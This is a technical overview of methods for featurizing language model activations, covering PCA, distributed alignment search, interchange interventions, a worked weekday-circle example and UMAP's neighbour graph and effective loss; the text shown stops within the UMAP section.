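# Principal component, UMAP, spline and normalising-flow featurizers for the geometry of model activations

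## What a featurizer does in a causal experiment

A featurizer is a function that turns a neural network's internal state into a short list of coordinates, ideally ones a person can name, such as the day of the week a sentence is about. Featurizers are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned. Researchers use them to study the shape of the network's internal states, and to edit those states and see how the output changes. Editing is harder because researchers have to convert the new coordinates back into an internal state the network can compute with.

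This report covers four families of featurizers. Principal component analysis finds the straight directions along which the states vary most. UMAP produces a low-dimensional map designed to keep neighbouring states close together. Splines are smooth curves or surfaces that pass through or close to average states. Normalising flows are neural networks whose inputs can be recovered exactly from their outputs.

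### Activations, lines and curves

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token position with a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so every position carries a running total called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for one input. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta used in many of the experiments below, has 32 layers, and each of its residual-stream activations has 4,096 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

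Reading a concept off a single entry of an activation vector rarely works. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have known since the 1980s that one artificial neuron can help represent several concepts. A change of coordinates is therefore needed, and the linear representation hypothesis is the simplest guess about which one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits this hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, so a concept is a direction and its strength is the distance along it. The second is that the model's state is a sparse sum of such representations, with only a few of the many active at once.

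Engels and colleagues dispute the first claim. In the openly available language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in calendar order around circles. Numbers also seem to lie on a curve. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cite earlier work that found numbers along a helix. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists numbers, weekdays and months as loops.

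The two coordinates of a point on a unit circle are not independent. If the first is 1, the second must be 0, and no rotation of the axes makes them independent. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible when no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat plane, but they object to the idea that one direction is enough.

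Such shapes are called manifolds. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional analogue that looks flat at close range. Its intrinsic dimension is how many numbers are needed to locate a point on it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, even when it lies in a plane inside a 4,096-dimensional space, because a single number, the angle, locates any point on it. The angle is called an intrinsic coordinate.

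The evidence that the weekdays form a continuous curve is weaker than the plots suggest. Seven days give seven clusters of activations, and whoever draws the curve chooses its path between them. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases like "very early on" and "very late on" shift a day's activation towards the previous or the next day, as expected if the arc represents time. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B. They found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. These results give little support for reading the arc as time of day.

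### Encoder, decoder and remainder

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define a featurizer as an invertible function from an activation to a new space, and a feature as one or more of the dimensions of that space. This is the cleanest case. A handful of coordinates cannot hold 4,096 numbers, though, so a featurizer that compresses needs three parts:

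- an encoder E, which turns an activation h into coordinates z = E(h);
- a decoder D, which turns coordinates back into an activation;
- a rule for the remainder, r = h − D(E(h)), which is whatever part of the activation the coordinates do not capture.

How an experiment treats the remainder is easy to overlook and can change the result. Mueller and colleagues keep the remainder of the input under study when they use sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The approximation is never perfect, so every edit adds the original reconstruction error back in. In their weekday experiments, Engels and colleagues instead replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all prompts. They worried that the model might hold a second copy of the day elsewhere in the activation, which would counteract the edit.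 Averaging removes such copies, but it also removes anything else the later layers need from that activation, so it suits a narrow task better than open-ended text.

### One interchange intervention

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but sets some of the network's coordinates to the values they take on another input, the source. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, with a variable for the carried 1. The base is "17+25=", where the carry is 1, and the source is "30+47=", where it is 0.

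1. Run the network on both prompts and record the activations h_b (base) and h_s (source) at a chosen layer and position, here the residual stream at the second number.
2. Encode both: z_b = E(h_b) and z_s = E(h_s).
3. Copy z_b, but overwrite the coordinates that supposedly hold the carry with their values from z_s. Call the result z*.
4. Decode z* into D(z*).
5. Restore the remainder of the base: h* = D(z*) + h_b − D(z_b).
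6. Put h* in the place of h_b, let the remaining layers finish the forward pass on the base prompt, and read the output.

With the carry forced to 0, the hypothesised algorithm turns 17+25 into 32. If the network also outputs 32, that is some evidence that the chosen coordinates hold the carry. An output of 42 would mean the swap had no effect on the answer, and 77 would suggest that the coordinates hold the whole sum of the source. Step 5 also ensures that if the experimenter swaps nothing, h* equals h_b exactly, however poor the encoder and decoder are.

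Causal abstraction is the theory behind the comparison. Geiger and colleagues treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables where a mechanism determines each variable's value from the values of others. An alignment matches each variable of the algorithm to part of the network, possibly after a change of coordinates. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable of the algorithm always has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network.

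Requiring the network to match the algorithm on every swap is strict, so in practice researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of base and source pairs for which the edited network gives the output the edited algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues give an example of a perfect score, using a small network whose weights they set by hand. The network takes two pairs of shapes and computes whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and every swap of an intermediate result gives the output the algorithm predicts. Trained networks usually score lower.

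The score depends heavily on the choice of pairs. If base and source have the same carry, an edit that does nothing passes the test. If the base is its own source, the measure becomes ordinary task accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note. A subtler problem arises with the multiple-choice questions in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, where the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then fetches the letter printed there. When both prompts label their options A to D, swapping the position and swapping the letter should produce the same output. If the source prompt uses other letters, swapping the position should produce the base's own letter at the source's answer position, while swapping the letter should produce the source's answer letter. Mueller and colleagues also discard every pair in which the unedited model gets either prompt wrong, so their accuracies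 help explain how the model succeeds but not why it makes errors.

### Steering paths

An interchange intervention switches from one value to another in a single step, while a steering path passes through the points between them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, define a steering path as a curve π(t) through activation space that starts at t = 0 and ends at t = 1. At each step the experimenter replaces the model's activation with π(t), finishes the forward pass and records the output distribution.

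In the weekday task, the prompts ask which day comes a given number of days after another. Each endpoint of a path is a centroid, the average activation over all prompts with the same answer. The experiment takes 50 points along each path, averages the outputs over 16 prompts, and tracks eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined.

The path between two activations h₀ and h₁ depends on the featurizer. A straight path interpolates between the activations, π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁. A manifold path interpolates between their intrinsic coordinates u₀ and u₁ and decodes the result with D, π(t) = D((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁). If the manifold is a circle, the straight path cuts across the inside while the manifold path follows the circle.

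Steering gives weaker evidence than interchange about how a model works. An interchange intervention swaps in coordinate values that the network itself produced on some input, although their combination with the rest of the base activation may be new. Most points on a steering path are synthetic, and some can be off-manifold, far from any activation that ordinary inputs produce. Geiger and colleagues describe an extreme case, a hidden vector that has the same value on every input. Changing it might well steer the output, but it cannot help the network tell inputs apart, and an interchange intervention on it would change nothing.

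### Presence and use

A plot that shows a circle, or a successful probe (a small model trained to predict a concept from activations), establishes that the information is there, but not that the later layers use it. GPT-2's activations contain the circles of days and months, for example, but the model does about as well as guessing at calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found that it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 about months. Guessing among the valid answers would get about 7 and 12.

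Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do much better (31 and 29 of the 49 weekday questions, 125 and 143 of the 144 month questions), and Engels and colleagues intervened on these two models. They trained a linear map from the activation at the starting day's token to a point on a unit circle, moved that point to another day's place, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the output almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect drops off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token. So both models use that circle for this task at the starting day's token, up to around those layers.

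Even this doesn't show what later layers use the circle for. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama handles the intermediate sums in weekday, month and hour questions in base ten, despite their natural periods of 7, 12 and 24. For example, four months after March is 3 + 4 = 7, and probes trained on ordinary addition can change that 7 to another number and steer the answer. The two findings seem compatible, since later layers may get the starting day from the circle while the addition happens in other coordinates.

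A null result is harder to interpret. If an edit has no effect, the network may not use the edited coordinates, or it may use a copy of the same information that the edit didn't change.

### The weekday example

Nobody can check 4,096 dimensions by hand, so the sections that follow share an invented case with three. Number the days k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday. Each activation is

h = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7), 0.1s),

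where s is +1 or −1 and records a separate yes-or-no fact about the input, unrelated to the day. The seven days sit at equal steps of about 51.4 degrees on a unit circle in the first two coordinates.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.000 | 0.000 | ±0.1 |
| Tuesday | 0.623 | 0.782 | ±0.1 |
| Wednesday | −0.223 | 0.975 | ±0.1 |
| Thursday | −0.901 | 0.434 | ±0.1 |
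| Friday | −0.901 | −0.434 | ±0.1 |
| Saturday | −0.223 | −0.975 | ±0.1 |
| Sunday | 0.623 | −0.782 | ±0.1 |

That makes fourteen possible activations. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, while the yes and no versions of one day are 0.2 apart. Suppose the later layers read the day from the angle and the fact from the sign of the third coordinate. An edit from Monday to Thursday then succeeds if it changes the angle to Thursday's and leaves the third coordinate unchanged. The fact changes the activation so little that a featurizer could miss it, but losing it would still make a network that depends on it perform worse.

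The first question about any featurizer is whether it can be inverted and, if not, what happens to the part of the activation it leaves out. The second is what shape it assumes: a flat subspace, a closed loop, an open curve, or nothing definite. The third is how much supervision it needs. Some methods need only activations, others need a label for each one, and others need a full hypothesis about the algorithm. The last is where the decoded points land, since a decoder returns an activation for any coordinates, including the centre of the weekday circle, where no day lies.

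## Principal components and other flat subspaces

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs only a set of activations, without labels or a hypothesis about the model's algorithm. It describes each activation by its position along the directions of greatest variation. Many researchers apply it before more elaborate methods. Wurgaft and colleagues, for instance, reduce Llama's activations to 64 principal components before fitting a curve to them.

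### Deriving the components and the edit

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts with N activations of d entries each. It subtracts their mean μ from each one and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix H. The singular value decomposition factors this matrix as H = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, one for each vector. The variance of the activations along the jth vector is σⱼ²/N. PCA keeps the first k vectors as the rows of a matrix P.

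From here on, h stands for an activation with the average μ subtracted. The encoder is z = Ph and the decoder is Pᵀz. The experimenter adds μ back before returning the activation to the network.

A course chapter from SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, derives PCA in two ways, by maximising the variance of the coordinates and by minimising the error of the reconstruction. Both give the same P, because Pythagoras' theorem splits the squared length of every activation into a captured part and a lost part:

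|h|² = |Ph|² + |h − PᵀPh|²

The left side doesn't depend on P, so capturing more means losing less.

To edit an activation, choose new coordinates z_new and compute

h_new = h + Pᵀ(z_new − Ph)

The rows of P are perpendicular and have length one, so PPᵀ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the rule by P therefore gives Ph_new = z_new, so the edit sets the coordinates to exactly the intended values. The edit leaves the remainder unchanged, because h_new − PᵀPh_new = h + Pᵀz_new − PᵀPh − Pᵀz_new = h − PᵀPh. In an interchange intervention, z_new is Ph_s, the coordinates of the source, and the rule becomes h_new = h_b + PᵀP(h_s − h_b).

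In the weekday example, the fourteen activations average to zero and have variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 along the three axes. With k = 2, PCA finds the plane of the circle. Moving a Monday activation with the fact set to yes, (1, 0, 0.1), to Thursday gives (−0.901, 0.434, 0.1). The fact stays at yes even if it was no in the Thursday source. Because the first two variances are equal, any two perpendicular axes in the plane would do equally well, so it would be a mistake to interpret either component on its own.

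### How many components to keep

The first two components of the weekday example hold 1/1.01 = 99.0% of the variance, but editing them cannot change the yes-or-no fact, because the rule leaves the third coordinate alone. A researcher looking for the fact in those two components would find nothing, even if the network's answer depended on it entirely. Explained variance measures how widely the activations spread, but a later layer can multiply a small coordinate by a large weight, so a low-variance component can still strongly affect the output. Keeping a third component would recover the fact, but then P would only rotate the whole space and no longer select a smaller subspace.

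SOCR names three ways to choose k:

- Parallel analysis keeps the components whose variance exceeds what the same data give after someone shuffles each column independently.
- The broken-stick rule compares each component's share of the variance with the average length of the corresponding piece of a stick broken at random.
- Cross-validation picks the k that best reconstructs activations left out of the fit.

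A circle splits its variance evenly between two components, so the first weekday component holds only 49.5% of the variance. The broken-stick rule compares that share with the average length of the longest piece when a stick is broken at random into three, which is 61.1% of the stick, so a strict reading of the rule would keep no components. More importantly, none of the three methods uses the network's output.

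In practice, researchers often choose k for convenience. Engels and colleagues kept five components in their weekday experiments to avoid overfitting. With 49 prompts and thousands of entries per activation, a linear probe on the full activations could fit almost any set of labels.

The largest components can also miss the shape of interest. Engels and colleagues looked for circles in groups of sparse-autoencoder directions and usually found them most clearly in the second and third components. The first component tracked an overall intensity, which appears as the circle's radius, so they suggest that a cone may describe the full shape better.

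### The straight line from Monday to Thursday

Finding the right plane does not describe the curve inside it. For example, the straight path from Monday at (1, 0) to Thursday at (−0.901, 0.434) has its midpoint at (0.050, 0.217), which is 0.22 of the radius from the circle's centre, where no activation occurs. The nearest real activations, Tuesday's and Wednesday's, are 0.81 away, almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87).

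How much this matters depends on what the later layers use. If they use only the angle, the line still passes through the days in order, but Monday and Thursday each take up 36% of its length, and Tuesday and Wednesday only 14% each. Along the arc, Monday and Thursday would each take up 17%, and Tuesday and Wednesday 33% each. A network that also responds to the distance from the centre might behave differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wurgaft and colleagues saw probability jump between non-adjacent days as they moved along such lines.

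PCA cannot detect the gap in the middle because it uses only averages and covariances, which very different shapes can share. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates this with three data sets that have identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. Fitting splines, which are curves, inside the PCA subspace is one way to capture the shape that PCA misses.

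### Waves from smooth data

PCA can also produce shapes that look more meaningful than they are. Suppose n items have a natural order, and the similarity between two items' activations depends only on how far apart the items are in that order. The similarity matrix is then constant along each diagonal, and the principal components of such a matrix are approximately sinusoidal. In a typical case, item t sits at a multiple of cos(πt/n) on the first component and a multiple of cos(2πt/n) on the second. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, which statisticians call the horseshoe.

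This can happen even when nothing in the data oscillates. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved it for a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, each step is nearly perpendicular to all the others, so the distance between two points depends only on the number of steps between them. Component k is then a cosine wave that accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely. A plot of the first two components could therefore mislead a reader, because it shows a clean arch even though the walk has no preferred direction.

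Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, trace the effect to archaeology, where D. Kendall found it in 1970 while putting finds in order, and to ecology and psychology. They applied multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA that starts from distances, to data on 401 members of the US House of Representatives and 669 votes from 2005. The result was two horseshoes, one for each party. In their model, the legislators lie on a straight line from left to right, and the bend appears because the analysis treats only short distances as reliable. If every distance were known exactly, the method would return the straight line.

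Small misalignments also produce waves. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, a neuroscience paper, gives the example of many neurons that respond with the same bump-shaped signal z(t), each shifted slightly in time. A neuron with shift τ responds approximately as z(t) + τz′(t), where z′ is the rate of change of z. PCA therefore finds z′ as an extra component, although there is only one signal. Dyer and Kording were commenting on M. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which named these patterns.

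In language models, waves along the principal components are perhaps more than an artefact. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur near each other in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that models which learn word vectors from such counts alone will arrange the months in waves along the principal components, and their predictions also match the internal representations of large language models. At moderate vector sizes, the months still form a circle when they delete every sentence that mentions two months together, because many other words vary with the season. So the waves are really in the activations, but they follow from the statistics of text and don't show that the model computes anything periodic.

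Approximating a curve in fewer dimensions can also give it ripples. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model represents character counts, considers a circle of unit vectors in which each is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to those further away. The full shape needs 150 dimensions. PCA's best approximation in five dimensions has ripples, much as a sharp signal rings when its high frequencies are removed.

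### Testing a ring

Comparing the variances of the components is an easy way to tell a ring from a horseshoe. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, a closed loop gives pairs of components, a sine and a cosine with the same frequency and variance, while an open line gives each component a different frequency. For phantom oscillations, *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) adds that lower frequencies explain more of the variance. The table applies the random-walk model to seven items, where a closed walk is one that must return to its start.

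| Component | Weekday example | Open random walk | Closed random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 63.1% | 33.2% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| 4 | – | 5.1% | 10.2% |

In real data, noise or a slightly stretched ring will split the pairs. The test also has limits, as the closed walk shows. Its first two components plot as a perfect ring even though a third of the variance lies outside that plane.

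The shape of the plot also depends on which components are plotted. In networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found circles whenever the two components had the same frequency. Components with different frequencies gave Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by plotting one wave against another. This mismatch explains the non-circular plots that had puzzled earlier researchers.

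Some patterns are hard to explain by smoothness. *From Neurons to Neutrons* reports that a network trained on nuclear physics separates even from odd proton numbers in its first two principal components. Smooth data would produce slow waves in those components, but a split between even and odd is the fastest alternation possible. The order of the items is also informative, because PCA does not use the labels. Seven clusters can be arranged around a ring in 360 different orders, ignoring rotation and direction, so calendar order has a 1 in 360 chance of arising by luck.

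Other tests don't depend on how a plot looks. *Context Is King* (2026) compares the similarities among activations with those a ring would produce, and tests whether the match is statistically significant. It also applies persistent homology, which links points at growing distances and records how long a hole in the shape lasts. Across eight models, the similarity score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the flatness of the ring and 0.83 with the models' behaviour. The models differ in size, and the paper warns that these comparisons are not independent of scale.

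None of these tests shows that the network uses the shape. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found a U-shape in the representations of the numbers from 0 to 100, but found that the shape was not causal.

### The circle experiments of 2024

Engels and colleagues believed they were the first to find circular representations of concepts that cause a language model's answers. The linear map they trained to place each day on the circle, here called Q, starts from the top five principal components and not from the whole activation. With centred activations and a new point c on the circle, their edit amounts to

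h_new = PᵀQ⁺c

where Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Q, which returns the smallest set of five coordinates that Q maps to c. The original activation h doesn't appear on the right, because the edit averages away everything except the circle.

They edited each of the 49 weekday prompts in six ways and each of the 144 month prompts in eleven, making 294 weekday edits and 1,584 month edits. They scored each edit by subtracting the target answer's logit (the score the model converts into a probability) from the original answer's. A negative number means the edit made the model favour the target. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the weekday edits averaged −2.58.

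The circle edits usually did better than swapping all five principal components with those of another prompt, but this doesn't show that the circle is a better description than the five-dimensional subspace. The swap left the remainder of the activation unchanged, so any second copy of the day there could have counteracted the swap but not the circle edit. A fair comparison would treat the remainder the same way in both.

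Two further experiments are more convincing. In Mistral's layer 5, Engels and colleagues moved the activation over a grid of 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, up to twice the circle's radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, which suggests the model uses the plane as a circle rather than as two separate scales. In the second experiment, they took a plane they had found earlier in a sparse autoencoder, without using day labels, and fitted only the circle inside it. At layer 8, this probe did slightly worse than the ordinary probe (−2.01). When they applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the ordinary one had almost no effect (0.029), while the one in the autoencoder's plane still worked (−2.32). The ordinary probe had apparently fitted details specific to layer 8.

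Later work gives the circles a narrower role. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama 3.1 8B does base-ten addition using waves of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and converts the sum back to a circular form only in its late layers. A researcher who plots an early or late layer would see the circle and could easily assume that the addition happens on it.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses directions by their causal effect and ignores their variance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it to replace a slow search over groups of neurons. It works as follows:

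1. Write down an algorithm the network might implement and pick one of its variables.
2. Rotate the base and source activations with an orthogonal matrix R, one that preserves lengths and angles.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
4. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with what the algorithm predicts for the same swap.
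5. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the two closer, and repeat over many pairs.

If P holds the first k rows of R, the edit is h_new = h_b + PᵀP(h_s − h_b), as in PCA. The two methods differ only in how they choose P.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate DAS with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs true if their sum exceeds 1.8. The base input (0, 1) has hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) has hidden values (0.60, 1.28). Changing only x₁ in the base to 1 should make the output true. Replacing the base's first hidden value with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still false. If the hidden values are rotated back by 20 degrees before the swap, each coordinate holds one input. Swapping the first coordinate and undoing that rotation then gives 0.60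 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the output is true. PCA can't identify this rotation if all four inputs are equally common, because the hidden values then vary equally in every direction.

In the weekday example, DAS with k = 1 and a hypothesis about the yes-or-no fact should find the third coordinate, even though it accounts for only 1% of the variance. One direction isn't enough for the day. Replacing only Monday's first coordinate with Thursday's puts the activation at (−0.901, 0), exactly halfway between Thursday and Friday. With k = 2, DAS can find the plane that contains the circle, but a straight steering path in that plane still cuts across the circle.

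DAS reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on two tasks, each with a different trained network. The first network received four items and had to decide whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. The directions DAS found there represented whether two items match, and couldn't be split into separate representations of the items. The second network was a pretrained language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". Its directions seemed to represent "dog entails mammal", but that representation was a combination of the two words' identities. An accuracy of 100% therefore doesn't determine which of these kinds of representation DAS has found.

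Unlike PCA, DAS also needs a full hypothesis about the algorithm, and the experimenter still has to choose k, the layer and the token position. Training gives DAS many ways to fit the output, so the score on new pairs matters more than the score on the training pairs. Nonlinear versions replace the rotation with a more flexible invertible function, which increases the risk of overfitting. Benchmark scores for PCA and DAS are comparable only if the reader accounts for the difference in supervision.

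### Dormant paths

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that an edit along a trained direction can change the output through a path the network doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a network maps an input x to three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

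With base x = 1 and source x = 5, a swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output. The same swap works for every pair of inputs, so the direction scores 100%. Yet the third value, which normally carries the information, is still 1. The swap changed the dormant second value using the difference between the inputs in the first value, which the output ignores. An interchange intervention on the dormant value alone would have done nothing, because it is zero on both inputs.

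Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in language models, both when the models recall facts and when they choose which of two names completes a sentence. They also describe a successful subspace edit, where earlier work on the model's circuits had already shown where to look.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most people would accept. They also argue that the examples from real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The small network illustrates the first point. Its output depends only on twice the second value plus the third, which equals x on every input. If this sum is taken as one of the axes, the network has a single working path and no dormant one. Which paths count as dormant therefore depends partly on the choice of axes, and DAS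 assumes that individual neurons are not special axes.

That reply is stronger for the residual stream than for layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, where the neurons are a natural set of axes. It also leaves the practical problem of choosing between directions. In the small network, swaps along (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) all score 100%, and testing on more inputs cannot distinguish them. Looking at the edited activation can help, because (3, 2, 1) has a non-zero second value, which the network never produces by itself. PCA avoids this problem because a value that never varies gets no weight in any component with positive variance. Its first component here is (1, 0, 1)/√2, and the swap along it gives (5, 0, 5), the network's real activation for the input 5.

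## UMAP and what its maps preserve

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) finds which activations are close neighbours and then draws a map, usually in two dimensions, meant to keep those neighbours together. Like PCA, it needs no labels, but it drops PCA's assumption that activations lie in a flat subspace. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) proposed it in *UMAP* as a general method of dimension reduction, and biologists now use it widely to plot single-cell data.

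### From neighbours to a map

UMAP builds a graph that links each activation to its neighbours, then lays that graph out on the map:

1. For each activation, find its k nearest neighbours. The software's default is 15.
2. Call the distance to the closest of them ρ.
3. Give a neighbour at distance d the weight w = exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), and choose the scale σ so that the k weights sum to log₂ k. The closest neighbour always gets a weight of 1.
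4. Each pair now has two weights, w measured from one end and w′ from the other. Either is 0 if that end doesn't count the other among its neighbours. Combine them into w + w′ − ww′. If w and w′ were the probabilities of two independent events, this would be the probability that at least one happens.
5. Place every activation on the map. The similarity of two map points at distance d is v = 1/(1 + a d^(2b)), where a and b follow from a minimum spacing that the user picks.
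6. Move the map points to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −Σ [w log v + (1 − w) log(1 − v)], where w is now the combined weight and the sum runs over all pairs.

The first term of the loss pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Almost all pairs are unlinked, so computing every push would be slow. UMAP uses negative sampling instead. It picks a link with probability w, pulls the two linked points together, then pushes one of them away from randomly chosen points (five by default).

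If we ignore the yes-or-no fact for now, setting k = 6 on the weekday circle makes each day a neighbour of the other six. The closest neighbours are 0.868 away, so ρ = 0.868. Monday has two neighbours at each of three distances, and their six weights sum to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 when σ is about 0.44.

| Days | Distance from Monday | Weight from Monday | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.868 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
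| Wednesday, Saturday | 1.564 | 0.206 | 0.370 |
| Thursday, Friday | 1.950 | 0.086 | 0.165 |

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) point out in *On UMAP's true loss function* that the UMAP software counts each point as its own first neighbour, so a user who wants six other neighbours has to ask for seven.

No map can reproduce these weights exactly. With a = b = 1, a similarity of 1 requires a distance of zero, so Tuesday would have to be at the same point as both Monday and Wednesday. But Monday and Wednesday should have a similarity of 0.37, which requires a distance of 1.30. The final layout is therefore a compromise that depends on how the optimisation handles this conflict.

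The final layout can also depend on where the points start. UMAP usually takes its initial layout from eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the link weights. For the weekday graph, these eigenvectors are one sine and one cosine wave, so the days already form a circle in calendar order before any point moves. Damrich and Hamprecht cite Kobak and Linderman, who credit this start for UMAP's reputation for good large-scale layouts. Kobak and Linderman found that t-SNE, an older method of the same kind, captures more large-scale structure when it starts similarly.

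### What the weights leave out

McInnes and colleagues derive the weights from two assumptions. The first is that the data are spread uniformly over a manifold if the unit of distance can vary from place to place, so UMAP gives each activation its own σ. The second is that the manifold is locally connected, meaning that no point is isolated from its nearest neighbour, so UMAP subtracts ρ.

Both assumptions discard information. If the weekday circle were twice as large, ρ and σ would both double and every weight would stay the same, so a tight cluster and a loose one can produce identical graphs. Even an activation far from all the others gets a link of weight 1 to its nearest neighbour. Two activations get a weight of 0 if neither is on the other's list of neighbours, whether they are fairly close or at opposite ends of the data. The user mostly chooses the spacing between close points on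 the map, through a setting that McInnes and colleagues call essentially aesthetic.

Losing long distances could be a particular problem for weekday data. Suppose an experimenter records activations for 20 prompts per day, and they form seven tight clusters. With the default of 15 neighbours, every neighbour of a Monday activation is another Monday activation, so no link joins Monday to Tuesday. The order of the days on the map would then depend on the initial layout and on chance, even though a PCA plot might show the ring clearly. Using more neighbours would restore the links but also average away fine detail.

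UMAP can also lose small differences. With all fourteen activations of the weekday example and k = 6, the yes and no versions of a day are each other's closest neighbours, joined by a link of weight 1. Links between neighbouring days have a combined weight of 0.60 if the fact is the same and 0.59 if it differs, so the graph contains almost no information about the fact.

McInnes and colleagues also warn that the axes of a UMAP map, unlike principal components, have no specific meaning. They add that random noise can look like structure, and that the approximations that make UMAP fast can give poor maps for data sets of fewer than 500 points. Engels and colleagues used only 49 weekday prompts.

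Some variants of UMAP preserve part of the information that the standard method loses. A survey by Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021), *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*, covers DensMAP, which adds a term to the loss function so that dense and sparse regions look different on the map.

### The loss UMAP actually minimises

Negative sampling was supposed to be a shortcut, but it changes what UMAP optimises. Damrich and Hamprecht worked out the average effect of the sampling. The pull on each pair has the intended weight w. The push should have a weight of 1 − w, which is close to 1 for most pairs, but its actual weight is

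c = (sᵢ + sⱼ)m / 2n

where sᵢ is the sum of the link weights at point i, m is the number of random points per link, and n is the size of the data set. The similarity that minimises the loss for a pair is then v* = w/(w + c) instead of w.

For 10,000 activations with the default settings, s is close to log₂ 15 = 3.9 and c is about 0.002. A link of weight 1 gets a target of 0.998, and a link of weight 0.165 gets 0.988. UMAP therefore treats nearly every link as full strength, and the calculation of ρ and σ hardly matters. Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on cell data from the worm *C. elegans* by reversing the weights, so that each cell's furthest neighbour got the largest weight. The map looked much the same, and they thought it was slightly better.

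Minimising UMAP's stated loss would not have worked well either. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) notes that doing so produces too much repulsion in practice. In one of Damrich and Hamprecht's tests, a layout with all the points infinitely far apart had a lower stated loss (62,959) than UMAP's map (70,235).

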